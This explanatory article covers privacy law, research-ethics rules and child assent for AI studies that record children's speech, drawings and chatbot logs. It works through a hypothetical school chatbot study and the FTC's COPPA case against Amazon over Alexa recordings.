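# Privacy and consent when AI research records children's speech and drawings

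## What is collected from children, and which rules apply

Some AI researchers study how children use chatbots, voice assistants and talking toys. Others build speech and image software for children and need examples from children to build it. Both groups hold voice recordings, drawings and conversation records from children too young to consent legally to research. Research ethics and privacy law limit what they may collect, how long they may keep it and whom they may share it with.

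Suppose a seven-year-old girl takes part in an AI study at her school. She talks with a chatbot on a tablet for twenty minutes, then draws what she thinks it looks like. The session produces an audio file, a transcript, the drawing and an interaction log, which records her exchanges with the system along with times, device details and account identifiers. The study's records also include the form her father signed the week before and a key, which is the list linking her name to the code number on all the other files.

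The audio file reveals the most about a child. *Protecting Privacy With Children's Voice Data* (Holmes, 2025) points out that a listener can guess a child's age and sex and hear her accent. A classroom microphone also picks up private conversations and the names of classmates and relatives. Speech therapists assess children from similar recordings, so the file can reveal a stammer or a speech delay even if the study had nothing to do with health. A transcript removes the voice but keeps the words, so if a child told the chatbot which street she lives in, or that her brother is in hospital, anyone with the file can find it with a text search.

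Children sign their drawings, draw the people they live with and write names next to them, so a picture may show who is in the household and who has left it. The interaction log, often stored on the servers of the company that runs the chatbot, shows when a child used the tablet. It also contains device details that can be traced to a person. According to the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, a hardware number can identify a device and through it the user. This matters less for a tablet that thirty pupils share than for one the family owns.

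The form carries the father's name and signature. Many studies add a background questionnaire. *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (Hansen, Dutta and Grand, 2025) lists its usual contents as ethnicity, race, languages spoken, known developmental delays, socio-economic status and the parents' education. The key contains nothing the girl said or drew, but whoever holds it can link her name to everything else collected.

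### Identified, pseudonymised and anonymised data

A direct identifier, such as a full name or an e-mail address, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier is shared by many people and singles someone out only in combination with other identifiers. The EDPB gives the example of a street where several people wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog. In the school study, "girl", "seven", "speaks Polish at home" and "stammers" each describe many children in the city, but all four together describe perhaps one child in the building. A child can be identifiable even if nobody learns her name, because the EDPB's test is whether someone can tell her apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently.

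Files that carry a child's name are identified data. Most teams soon replace the name with a code and lock away the key that links the two. The data are then pseudonymised rather than anonymous, because a team that holds the key can quickly link each code back to a child. Hansen and colleagues recommend such a code but misleadingly call it a "unique anonymized identifier".

Anonymised data are data from which nobody can identify the girl by any means reasonably likely to be used. The risk does not have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant in practice. The EDPB proposes three checks:

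- No Record Isolation: the dataset contains no combination of details that belongs to a single child.
- No Linkage: nobody can match her record to information about her held somewhere else.
- No Inference: nobody can work out something specific about her that depends on her own data and could affect her. A conclusion that would follow from facts about seven-year-olds in general does not count.

Data that pass all three are safe to treat as anonymous. Failing one calls for a closer look and does not settle the matter.

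A class average, such as the average number of questions children asked the chatbot, will normally count as anonymised data. The girl's audio file is unlikely to, even after the team has destroyed the key, because her teacher would recognise her voice. Holmes writes that removing names works for text, but in a recording the voice itself can identify the speaker. Engineers can alter a recording to make the speaker harder to recognise, a technique known as voice anonymisation, but the result is not necessarily anonymised data.

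Whether data count as personal also depends on who holds them. Personal data are information about a person who is identified or can be identified from it, alone or with other information. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, as Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*. So if a university sends coded transcripts to an independent laboratory that has no key and no realistic way of identifying the children, the transcripts may be anonymous at the laboratory but personal data at the university. A transcription company working on the university's instructions, however, handles personal data even if it never sees the key, because the EDPB judges the company's data from the university's point of view. Anonymity is harder still to establish for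 published transcripts, because the researchers have to consider every likely reader, and some readers may know the family.

Researchers should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while the children remain identifiable. On the Board's reading, the form the father signed is therefore wrong if it promises anonymous recordings while the key is in a drawer. The Board also advises holders of anonymised data to repeat their assessment periodically, because it expects AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to cut the time and cost of re-identification. EU institutions are negotiating changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, although White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep its definition of personal data and add standards for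 pseudonymisation.

### Permission, assent and consent

Consent, in the strict sense, is the agreement of someone who can legally decide for themselves. The US research rules define a child as a person below the legal age for consenting to the procedures the research involves. They therefore use other words for what happens in a study like this one. In the eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, permission is the agreement of a parent or guardian to the child's taking part, and assent is the child's own "affirmative agreement". Failing to object does not count as assent. A girl who sits down at the tablet in silence because an adult told her to has not assented to anything. (European documents and company policies tend to write "parental consent" where the US research rules have "permission".)

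A child should be asked for her agreement even if her father has already said yes, because they are answering different questions. He can judge whether the study is sensible and what a company might do with a recording in ten years, while she knows whether she wants to talk to this machine today and whether she minds strangers keeping her drawing. He is also not in the room when she gets bored or upset. A seven-year-old may not understand what training a model means, which is a good reason to require a parent's permission as well, but doesn't justify ignoring her if she wants to stop.

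The same idea has a basis in international law. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her (Article 12). Her views must be given weight according to her age and maturity. Parents are to guide her in a way that fits her "evolving capacities" (Article 5). Article 13 protects her freedom of expression, including in art, and Article 16 protects her from arbitrary or unlawful interference with her privacy. Article 3 makes her best interests a primary consideration, and adults will sometimes judge those differently from her, so these rights do not give her a veto over every decision.

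In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of the Child wrote that consent to the use of a child's data should come before processing starts, from the child or, depending on age and capacity, from a parent. It also wrote that families should be able to withdraw consent and delete data stored unlawfully or unnecessarily. The United States has signed but not ratified the Convention, so American researchers meet these ideas mostly through their own ethics rules. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in September 2026 that the Convention covers AI like everything else and that children are "often the last to be asked for their views". Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026) reports that his office and its partners had surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries, whose worries included the misuse of personal data.

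### Research ethics and privacy law

Before recording begins, an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, must approve the study plan, including how the researchers will ask parents and children for permission. According to Hansen and colleagues, this step is mandatory for recordings of children's speech and can take months. The researchers must explain where they will store the data, how they will use it and how they will protect the child's privacy.

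Privacy law governs the data and the organisations that handle them, including companies. In the US, the main statute for young children is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers online services that collect personal information from children under 13. The GDPR is broader and applies to universities as well as companies in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein; the UK has its own version. GDPR.eu's *Recital 38 Special protection of children’s personal data*, part of the GDPR's preamble, calls for specific protection for children because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. Both sets of rules address data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what the stated purpose needs, and the retention period, which is how long data are kept before deletion.

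Research ethics rules and privacy law can both apply to the same twenty-minute session. The ethics board reviews the session, while the company behind the chatbot must follow privacy law when it handles the interaction log. If the company later uses that log to improve its product, an ethics board may never know.

Satisfying one set of rules does not satisfy the other. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), also a draft, treat agreement to take part in a study separately from consent under the GDPR. A European university may need the father's permission on ethical grounds but process the data on another legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. If he later withdraws his permission, his daughter leaves the study, but the university can refuse to erase her data if erasure would probably make the research impossible or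 seriously impair it, provided that the university has proper safeguards in place.

The two sets of principles differ most on secondary use, meaning use for a purpose or by a team other than the original one, as when a researcher reuses old recordings. On the EDPB's reading, European law presumes that further scientific research is compatible with the original purpose of collection, though the new use must still be lawful. The United Nations committee is stricter, holding that data gathered for a defined purpose should be kept to that purpose, with some room for other uses that would benefit the child.

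### Why researchers want children's speech

Speech recognition software works badly for children, partly because it has been trained on recordings of so few of them. Children's voices are higher, but the bigger problem is that they are still learning to make the sounds. They learn "m" and "b" early and "r" and "th" later, and error rates for preschoolers can reach 40%, according to Holmes. *ChildVox* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyses the sounds children make, reviews earlier tests and notes that children's pronunciation and the way they hold a conversation add to the difficulty.

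The highest error rates reported for children's speech need careful interpretation. *BabAR* (2026) tested two systems built on adult speech on everyday recordings of young children and found error rates above 120% for phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. (The rate can exceed 100% because it includes sounds the software inserted that nobody made.) Similar systems stay below 10% on adults, but those adults were reading aloud in clean conditions. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because it measured errors on children and adults in the same collections of conversations. Error rates were still markedly higher for the children, and highest for those with more severe autism symptoms. The recordings that would most help improve these systems are therefore also among the most sensitive.

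Little children's speech data is available. Hansen and colleagues compare about 230 transcribed hours in My Science Tutor, the largest corpus of American children's speech they knew of, with some 30,000 hours in each of several adult collections, about 130 times as much. Other English collections of children's speech are smaller. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILDES-Aligned*, report 9 hours in one well-known corpus and about 75 in another, and add that many more corpora are private. Some languages have almost no data. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) reports that there is no dataset of native Italian children's speech, and lists privacy rules for minors among the obstacles to sharing data.

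More data helps software recognise children's speech. Zheng and colleagues searched CHILDES, a large archive of conversations between children and adults, and extracted 413 hours of usable recordings of children aged six months to fourteen years. They trained existing recognisers further on the cleanest 283 hours. The word error rate (words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the words actually spoken) fell by up to 19.5% relative to its earlier level, averaged over four other collections. But language researchers built the archive to study how children learn to talk, so training speech recognition on it is secondary use. A parent who signed a form for a study of first words may not have expected this use.

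AI adds to older worries about recording children. A recording that a linguist would once have played back and filed can now be used to train a model that thousands of people use, and deleting the audio afterwards does not undo the training. The EDPB warns of attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models. Voices are also easier to exploit than they used to be. Software can turn the girl's recording into a voiceprint, a numerical template for recognising a speaker, and compare it with other recordings. Voice-cloning software can imitate a speaker from a sample.

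Research teams that work with adults often send their audio to a commercial service for transcription. Hansen and colleagues warn that the institution may forbid this for children's recordings, because it is not always clear whether such services keep copies. Teams often have to recruit and train their own transcribers instead. Those transcribers should mark the time whenever someone says the name of a person, school or street, so that the team can discard those stretches of audio before any software processes the rest.

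## A school study with a chatbot and drawings under US ethics review

In a hypothetical study, researchers at an American university want to know how seven-year-olds picture a chatbot. At one elementary school, 60 children each talk to a chatbot on a tablet for 20 minutes and then draw what they think is inside the chatbot, while a researcher sits at the next table. The team keeps the audio, the drawings and the interaction logs. The chatbot runs on a commercial company's model, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), funds the study.

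The grant matters because the federal research rules, in title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46), apply mostly to federally funded research. Subpart A, known as the Common Rule, covers research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Subpart D, *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), adds protections for children in research that HHS conducts or supports. The Department of Education has its own version of subpart D. If a private foundation paid for the study, subpart D might not legally bind the team, although many universities hold all their research to the same standard. These rules would not normally apply to a chatbot company that tested its product on the same children with its own money, but COPPA might.

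### Human subjects and exemptions

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The university team is doing research in this sense because it wants to learn about seven-year-olds in general, whereas a teacher who lets her class try the chatbot so that she can plan next week's lessons is not.

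The children are human subjects because the researchers interact with them, or change their surroundings for the research, and then analyse what they find. This is true even if nobody records their names. A laboratory that merely received the files later would be studying human subjects only if it could readily identify the children. The European test for identifiability is wider. The American test can change, because the rules direct federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, with help from experts in re-identification.

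Some research on people is exempt from most of these rules, including the ones on consent. The chatbot study would probably be exempt if its participants were adults. The Common Rule exempts surveys and interviews if, for instance, a leak of the answers would not damage anyone's reputation, finances or job prospects. It also exempts short, harmless tasks, such as playing an online game, that adults agree to beforehand. Neither exemption covers children, who have only a narrower one for educational tests and for observation of public behaviour in which the researchers take no part. The observation part does not apply when a researcher sets up a conversation between a child and a chatbot, because that counts as taking part.

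The team might also hope to use the exemption for normal educational practices in schools, which does apply to children. They would have a reasonable case if the school already taught with the chatbot and the study compared two ways of teaching with it. But taking pupils out of class to talk to the chatbot, and keeping the audio, is hard to describe as normal practice.

Another exemption that applies to children's data allows a later team to analyse the transcripts after the study ends without new permission. The team must record the information so that nobody can readily tell who the children are, and it must not contact or re-identify them. The form that parents sign at the start may therefore be their only chance to object.

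(Older guidance cites these exemptions by different numbers. HHS's answers to common questions about research with children, for example, place the survey exemption at 46.101(b)(2), while the current rules have it at 46.104(d)(2). The Federal Register's *Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2024) brought subpart D into line with the new numbering and made no substantive change.)

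### The minimal-risk test

Since no exemption applies, the university's ethics board reviews the study. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the university. Its most important decision is whether the study poses more than minimal risk, meaning more risk than children face in daily life or in routine examinations or tests. HHS tells boards to consider what kind of harm could occur, how likely it is and how serious it would be. Boards also take precautions into account, so whether a session exceeds minimal risk can depend on how the team runs it.

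Talking to a machine is an ordinary experience for many children. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) surveyed 166 Scottish pupils aged 8 to 11 and found that 92% had a smart speaker at home. But a board should not treat all recording as an everyday risk just because household devices already make recordings. Using a speaker at home does not give a child's voice to a research team that may archive it for others to study. If boards judged everyday risk by what companies already do, the standard would fall each time a company collected more data.

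The greater risk is what a child might tell the chatbot. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) warns that follow-up prompts that keep users engaged, such as "tell me more", can lead children to disclose things they would otherwise keep to themselves. It also cites developmental research in which children aged two to seven often struggled to tell machine companions from living beings. A seven-year-old who thinks the chatbot is her friend may tell it about her parents' arguments, and the research team would then have a recording of what she said.

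The team can reduce this risk before applying for review. It can instruct the chatbot to talk about animals, games and computers, not to ask about families or addresses, and to drop a topic when the child does. It should test those instructions with adults playing children, because chatbots do not always follow them. The researcher at the next table can end a conversation that goes wrong, and the team can remove names from the audio before sharing anything. With these precautions, a board would probably find the risk minimal. The team would find it much harder to justify using an unrestricted commercial chatbot without supervision.

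The board then has to place the study in one of four categories:

| Section | Research it covers | Parents who must agree | Fit with the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | One can be enough | Good, if the board finds the risk minimal |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | One can be enough | Poor, because a 20-minute chat does little for the child |
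| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk and no direct benefit, but likely to yield vital knowledge about the children's own disorder or condition | Both, with exceptions | None, because the study is not about a disorder or condition |
| 46.407 | Research that fits none of the above but could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Both, with exceptions | Needs approval from the HHS secretary |

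Under section 46.404 (*Research not involving greater than minimal risk* in the eCFR), the board has to find only that the risk is minimal and that the team has adequate plans to seek the children's assent and their parents' permission. The other categories offer the team little help. NIH's *Research Involving Children* states that studies under 46.406 may not enrol healthy children, and approval under 46.407 involves a panel of experts and a period of public comment, which hardly anyone would attempt for a study of drawings. In practice, if the board decides the risk is more than minimal, the team has to redesign the study or give it up. A project on how children who stammer talk to chatbots might qualify under 46.406, but only if it could yield vitally important knowledge about stammering.

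This puts some pressure on the board to call the risk minimal. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the rules for HHS, recommends in *Special Protections for Children as Research Subjects* that boards record their reasons for choosing a category. A written reason is useful here because a minimal-risk finding can also reduce supervision. Minimal-risk studies often qualify for expedited review, and those that do need no yearly review unless the board asks for one. The board may then never check whether the team deleted the audio when it promised to.

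### Permission from a parent

For a study under 46.404, the board may accept one parent's permission. When the rules call for both parents' permission, one parent's is still enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or if only one has legal responsibility for the child. A guardian can sign instead, but only if state or local law authorises that person to consent to the child's general medical care. A foster parent may not have this authority, so the team should ask who does before it accepts a signature. The school principal does not qualify as a guardian, and can decide whether the researchers may enter the building but cannot give permission on behalf of 60 families.

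Getting signatures is slow, so researchers in schools have long been drawn to opt-out letters, which ask parents to reply only if they object. OHRP states that an opt-out procedure "is not consistent with the regulatory requirement" for parental permission. Suppose a team writes to 84 families, and 60 sign the form, six refuse and 18 do not answer. The study would have 60 children under the ordinary rule. An opt-out would raise that to 78 by adding the children whose parents did not answer, but those parents may never have opened the envelope, may not read English, or may have meant to refuse and forgotten.

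A school can still use an opt-out letter lawfully if the board has first waived the requirement for permission. The letter is then a courtesy, or a condition that the board has added. For a waiver, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the board to find and document all of the following:

- The research poses no more than minimal risk.
- The team could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
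- If the team uses identifiable information, it could not practicably do the research without it.
- The waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, the team will give participants or their representatives more information afterwards.

The chatbot study does not meet the practicability condition for a waiver of parental consent. It needs only 60 families from one school, and the team can mail them consent forms or send the forms home with the children. Slow replies would be inconvenient, but the team could send reminders, translate the forms and set up a table at the school gate. A waiver would be easier to justify for a study of thousands of old records whose subjects had moved away. The University of Oregon's *Passive Parental Consent (opt-out consent)* applies the same conditions to school studies, and Georgia Southern University's *Is passive or opt-out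 consent allowable?* advises researchers not to use passive consent at all when they record participants.

Boards can also waive parental permission when requiring it would not protect the child, as in research on neglected or abused children. They must then replace it with another safeguard, such as an independent advocate. Nothing about the chatbot study would justify this waiver.

### What the form should tell parents about the recording

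The Common Rule lists what every consent form must contain, including the purpose of the study, its length and procedures, foreseeable risks, how far the records will be kept confidential, whom to contact and the right to stop without penalty. The form must open with the key facts that would help someone decide whether to take part. It may not ask parents to sign away legal rights, and the person who signs gets a copy. The list doesn't include AI companies or model training, but researchers must also give parents the information that "a reasonable person would want to have", and a reasonable parent would want to know which company will receive recordings of their child's voice.

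For the invented study, the part about the recording could read as follows:

- Two researchers and one transcriber, all employed by the university, will listen to your child's recording. Her teacher will not.
- While your child talks, the company that runs the chatbot (its name goes here) will receive her voice and turn it into text. Our contract requires the company to delete both within 30 days.
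- Neither the company nor the university will use her voice, words or drawing to train an AI model.
- We will delete the audio by June 30, after checking the transcript against it. We will keep the transcript, the log and the drawing for five years.
- We will not share the audio with anyone else. After removing names, we may share the transcript and a scan of the drawing with other researchers, who may use them in new studies without asking you again.
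- You can withdraw your child at any time. If you tell us by June 30, we will delete everything we have from her. On that day we will destroy the list that links names to code numbers, and after it we will not be able to find her files.

The team has to check each of these statements against what will happen in practice. If the company's standard terms let it train on conversations, the promise about training is false until someone at the university negotiates different terms. If the team itself wants to train a speech recogniser, it should ask permission in a separate question, so that parents can say no and still let their child take part. The deadline for withdrawal would then have to fall before training starts, because deleting a child's data afterwards cannot undo the training. The promise of confidentiality also needs an exception, since staff may have a legal duty to report suspected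 abuse.

The sentence about other researchers is there because the rules require the team to tell parents either that it might remove identifying details and share the data for future use without asking again, or that it will never do so. Removing names does not disguise a voice, so in the sample form the team promises to share only the transcript, never the audio. A team that wants to archive recordings can ask for what the rules call broad consent. It must describe the kinds of research and institutions involved and how long the archive will keep the data, which may be indefinitely. If a parent refuses broad consent, no board can later override the refusal.

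The rules set no retention period for children's recordings. The university must keep its records of the ethics review for at least three years after the research ends, but this is no reason to keep the audio. If the team keeps the recordings for many years, the children will become adults, at 18 in most states, and their parents' permission will no longer cover them. According to HHS, researchers still analysing data they can readily trace to a person must then get that person's consent or a waiver. For a child recorded at seven, that is eleven years later, when the team may no longer know where she lives.

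### What children understand

Subpart D sets no minimum age for assent. The board considers the children's ages, maturity and psychological state when deciding whether they can assent, and it can decide for the whole group or child by child. *Why children's research assent matters* reports that the World Health Organization recommends involving children from about the age of seven, which is about the age of the children in the invented study.

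Children of about this age generally understand what will happen to them better than they understand research. *Child's assent in research* describes how Rona Abramovitch and colleagues questioned 21 children aged five and six about a psychology study. Most could reasonably describe what would happen, but only 10% understood why the researchers were doing it. Tara Burke and colleagues asked 251 children aged 6 to 15 about medical research. Among those aged six to nine, 62% could reasonably describe what the doctors and nurses would do, but only 24% could say what "research" means, compared with 72% of adults. In the same age group, 73% understood the purpose of the study, far more than the 10% in Abramovitch's. These children were older, and the two teams asked about different kinds of research, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

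A board that took the low scores to mean that seven-year-olds cannot assent would set the bar too high. *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies* cites Roth-Cline and Nelson's argument that a child who cannot grasp the foreseeable risks may still be able to agree or refuse. For younger children, HHS similarly advises researchers to focus on what taking part will be like. The expert panel in *Development of a consensus operational definition of child assent for research* set a somewhat higher standard. It said children should understand the basic facts about the study, see at a rudimentary level how those facts apply to them, and choose without pressure.

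Other people will hear a recording later, and children often do not realise this about the devices they already use. Besides the questionnaire, Andries and Robertson interviewed 28 children in ten small groups at two Scottish primary schools in 2022. *Children's understanding of smart speakers*, which sums up the work, reports that most of the children did not know that people at home or staff at the company could review what they said to the speaker, and that many were horrified to learn it. Some thought the devices might pass secrets to one another. In the questionnaire, 71% said they would be upset if strangers could listen to everything they told their speaker, while 34% said so about people in their own home. The youngest were the most trusting. Among the eight-year-olds, 49% trusted the speaker as much as a friend and another 13% trusted it more, compared with 28% and 9% in the whole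 sample.

These figures call for caution because only two of the 28 children interviewed were under eight, and both schools were in fairly well-off areas. Asking about strangers listening to everything also invites a worried answer, and when the question came up in one group interview, a boy called out "Stranger danger!" But the children's lack of knowledge is harder to attribute to the wording, and it bears directly on assent. A child who says yes to "Can we record you?" may think her words will stay on the tablet. If so, her agreement to talk to it doesn't cover letting three strangers listen. The researcher has to tell her about them, even though some children will then refuse.

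### Asking the child, and letting her stop

The researcher talks to each child alone, after a parent has signed and before switching on the recorder. (HHS also accepts the reverse order for minimal-risk studies in schools, as long as no child starts before a parent has agreed.) The researcher might say something like this:

> Hi, I'm Maya. I want to find out what kids think about computers that talk. If you like, you can talk to the one on this tablet for about 20 minutes, and then draw what you think is inside it. It sounds friendly, but it isn't a person. This little machine will record your voice. Later, three grown-ups you haven't met will listen to the recording, and the company that made the talking computer will get your words too. I won't play it to your teacher or your family. But if you say something that makes me worried you're not safe, I'll have to tell someone who can help.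 I'd like to keep your drawing too, but you can say no to that. You don't have to do any of this, and nobody will be cross. If you want to stop after you've started, you can say "stop", turn over this red card or just get up. Would you like to try it, or would you rather do a puzzle in the library?

Before starting, the researcher asks the child to say in her own words what she will do, who will hear her voice and how she can stop. If she answers that only the tablet will hear her, the researcher can record a sentence, play it back and explain again. A child who still does not understand, or only shrugs, goes to the library. OHRP points out that students may feel pressure to join a study when everyone else in the class does, so the puzzle there has to be a real alternative. If there are stickers, the children in the library should get them too.

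The rules do not require the child to sign anything, and the board decides how the team should document assent. NIH's board prefers a written form where possible, but for children who are only learning to read, a dated note by the researcher is a more honest record than a signature on a form they could not understand.

Where the board has required assent, a child's refusal overrides her parent's permission. HHS is clear about this for a child who declines at the outset, and the right to stop at any time means it also applies during the session. Few seven-year-olds will say that they are withdrawing from a study; they are more likely to go quiet, slide off the chair or ask when lunch is. The researcher should treat any of these as a reason to pause the recorder and ask once, in a neutral voice, whether the child wants to carry on. The chatbot also needs instructions for these situations, so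 that it does not answer "I want to go now" with another question. The study plan should also settle what happens to anything already recorded. The simplest rule is to delete it unless the child says the team can keep it.

A board can waive assent on three grounds. The first is that the children's capability is so limited that they cannot reasonably be consulted, which would make little sense for children who can hold a 20-minute conversation. The second is that the research offers an important benefit to the child's health or well-being that is not available elsewhere, which is meant for cases such as an experimental treatment. The third is that the study meets the conditions for a waiver of permission, but asking 60 children a question is plainly practicable.

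Even where researchers must ask for children's assent, they sometimes do it badly or not at all. *Why children's research assent matters* cites parents' reports that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join a randomised trial. That evidence comes from medicine, where parents may have strong reasons to decide alone that don't apply to a chatbot study.

### School records and AI tools

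The school has its own duties under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education. FERPA generally forbids these schools to disclose identifiable information from a pupil's education records without a parent's written consent. Education records relate directly to a pupil and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it. This usually excludes recordings that the university makes and keeps for its own research, but they can count as education records if the school stores copies, or if the school provides the chatbot for lessons and the logs are stored in the school's account. FERPA's regulations also treat biometric records, such as voiceprints and handwriting, as identifying, so removing names from such files may not be enough.

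FERPA is most likely to affect the study when the researchers want records the school already has, such as reading scores, home language or a list of pupils in speech therapy. The parent's form can cover this if it is signed and dated and specifies the records, the purpose and who will receive them. FERPA makes an exception for studies that an organisation carries out on a school's behalf, for example to improve teaching, but it requires a written agreement and the destruction of the data once the study no longer needs them. A university project on how children imagine chatbots may not qualify. Finding the families raises the same issue, since a class list with addresses comes from school records. The easy solution is for teachers to send out the forms, as they did in Andries and Robertson's study, so that the team never learns the names of families who do not reply.

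An ethics board cannot waive FERPA. Oregon State University's *Research with Children* states that when a board waives parental permission because asking parents would not protect the children, the waiver must still be consistent with FERPA and the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment. The amendment restricts surveys that ask pupils about matters such as religion, family income or mental health. The chatbot study has no such questions on its list, but the chatbot might ask one if it goes beyond the list.

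Nothing in 45 CFR 46 deals specifically with AI tools, and universities have begun to fill the gap. In September 2025, Northeastern University's *AI Systems Used in Human Subjects Research* (2025) introduced a pilot form for studies that use AI to transcribe interviews, have participants interact with a chatbot or develop new algorithms from participants' data. Investigators must explain risks such as bias and fabricated output, and how they will tell participants about the AI. The university says the form collects information earlier and does not change its expectations. The invented study would need the form because it uses a chatbot, and transcription software, if the team used it, would be a second reason.

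The University of Wisconsin–Madison requires researchers to describe any use of AI in their application and wait for the board's approval before they begin. They must first classify their data by sensitivity, then choose a tool the university has approved for that class. Only two approved tools, Zoom and Webex, offer AI transcription. Researchers who prefer another company's product must find out whether it needs a cybersecurity review. Under a rule like this, a research assistant could not simply upload recordings of 60 children to a free transcription website.

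A tool approved for how it handles data may still transcribe young children's speech inaccurately. The transcripts will be kept for five years, and an error could record a child as saying something she never said. The team should therefore have a person check every transcript against the audio before the June 30 deletion, and plan staff time for about 20 hours of recordings.

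## Amazon's Alexa recordings and the US online privacy rule for children

No ethics board reviews what will happen to the recording when a child talks to a smart speaker at home. In the United States, the child's main protection is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The Justice Department applied that law to voice recordings in 2023, when it sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that writes the COPPA rule. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and change its practices, so the government never had to prove its allegations at trial.

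Alexa starts recording when it detects its "wake" word. According to the FTC's advice to businesses about the case, Amazon saved each request as both an audio file and a written transcript. More than 800,000 children had Alexa profiles, which contained their names, birth dates and genders and linked to a parent's profile. Amazon connected each child's audio and transcripts to the child's profile with persistent identifiers, which are codes that stay with a user or device over time.

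According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's recordings forever unless a parent asked for their deletion. Even then, it deleted files from some databases but kept transcripts in others, in a form it could still use to develop products. Parents had no way of knowing that the transcripts remained. For at least a year, 30,000 employees also had access to Alexa users' recordings, and many of them had no business need for it.

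The government alleged that Amazon broke the COPPA rule in three ways:

- It kept children's recordings indefinitely, although section 312.10 let companies keep such data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection.
- It did not fully delete children's data when parents told it to, as section 312.6 requires.
- It did not give parents the complete and truthful notice that section 312.4 requires, because what it told them about deletion was wrong.

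The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* describes the order that a federal court then entered. The order required Amazon to delete any child's profile unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep it, and to tell parents about the change. It also banned Amazon from creating or improving any product with voice recordings and other data that customers had told it to delete.

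The penalty comes to about $31 per child profile, which Amazon could easily afford. The ban probably matters more to a company that builds speech software, but it is fairly narrow. As the two agencies describe it, Amazon may still train its software on recordings that parents leave in place, if it follows the COPPA rule. Neither agency mentions requiring Amazon to delete models it had already trained.

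### Why the recordings were valuable

Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review the recordings and to improve speech recognition. The FTC focused on speech recognition when it announced the settlement. It said the recordings gave Amazon "a valuable database for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children", because children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults.

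Researchers who build speech software for children have little data to work with. If each of the 800,000 children had spoken to Alexa for one minute in total, Amazon would have held more than 13,000 hours of speech, nearly 60 times as much as the My Science Tutor corpus. Amazon's recordings also came from homes, where the product has to work, and engineers could have sorted them by age using the birth dates in the profiles.

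Training on these recordings could also have helped children by making Alexa better at understanding them. But a university team has to recruit families, explain the study and accept refusals before it records any speech, whereas Amazon collected its recordings as a by-product of a service. According to the government, Amazon also improved Alexa with some recordings that it should already have deleted. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

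### Which organisations COPPA covers

The eCFR's current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* defines an operator as anyone who runs a website or online service for commercial purposes and collects personal information from its users, or has someone else collect it. An operator must comply with the rule if its service is directed to children or if it actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child.

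The definition excludes nonprofits that are exempt from the FTC's general consumer-protection powers. COPPA therefore largely leaves out universities and nonprofit archives, even when they record hundreds of children. The FTC estimates that the rule covers about 6,140 operators, at least 94% of them small businesses.

A university study can still involve one of these operators, since a company may have COPPA duties of its own if children in the study use its reading app or chatbot. An app with cartoon animals is fairly easy to classify, because the FTC considers features such as subject matter, animated characters and music when it decides whether a service is directed to children. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. Its operator has no COPPA duties towards a child it does not know about, but if researchers tell the company that they will be testing the chatbot with seven-year-olds,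 it would be hard for the company to claim it did not know. The company's duties are less certain if the university builds its own app and only sends the audio to the company's model for processing, since the children are then using the university's service. A team in that position should get legal advice before it starts recording.

Schools cannot simply consent on parents' behalf. In 2024 the FTC proposed an exception letting schools authorise some data collection without parental consent. It did not adopt the exception because the Department of Education was planning to amend the FERPA rules on pupils' records, and the FTC wanted to avoid a conflict. The FTC said it would keep applying its existing guidance on educational technology. A research team that brings a commercial app into a classroom should ask the parents for consent.

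### Voice recordings, voiceprints and data derived from them

The FTC amended the rule in April 2025, for the first time since 2013, and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. An audio file that contains a child's voice has counted as personal information since 2013, and the amendments added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints. The FTC (2025) says it added them because somebody who obtains a child's voiceprint may be able to identify her for the rest of her life, whereas she can change her e-mail address.

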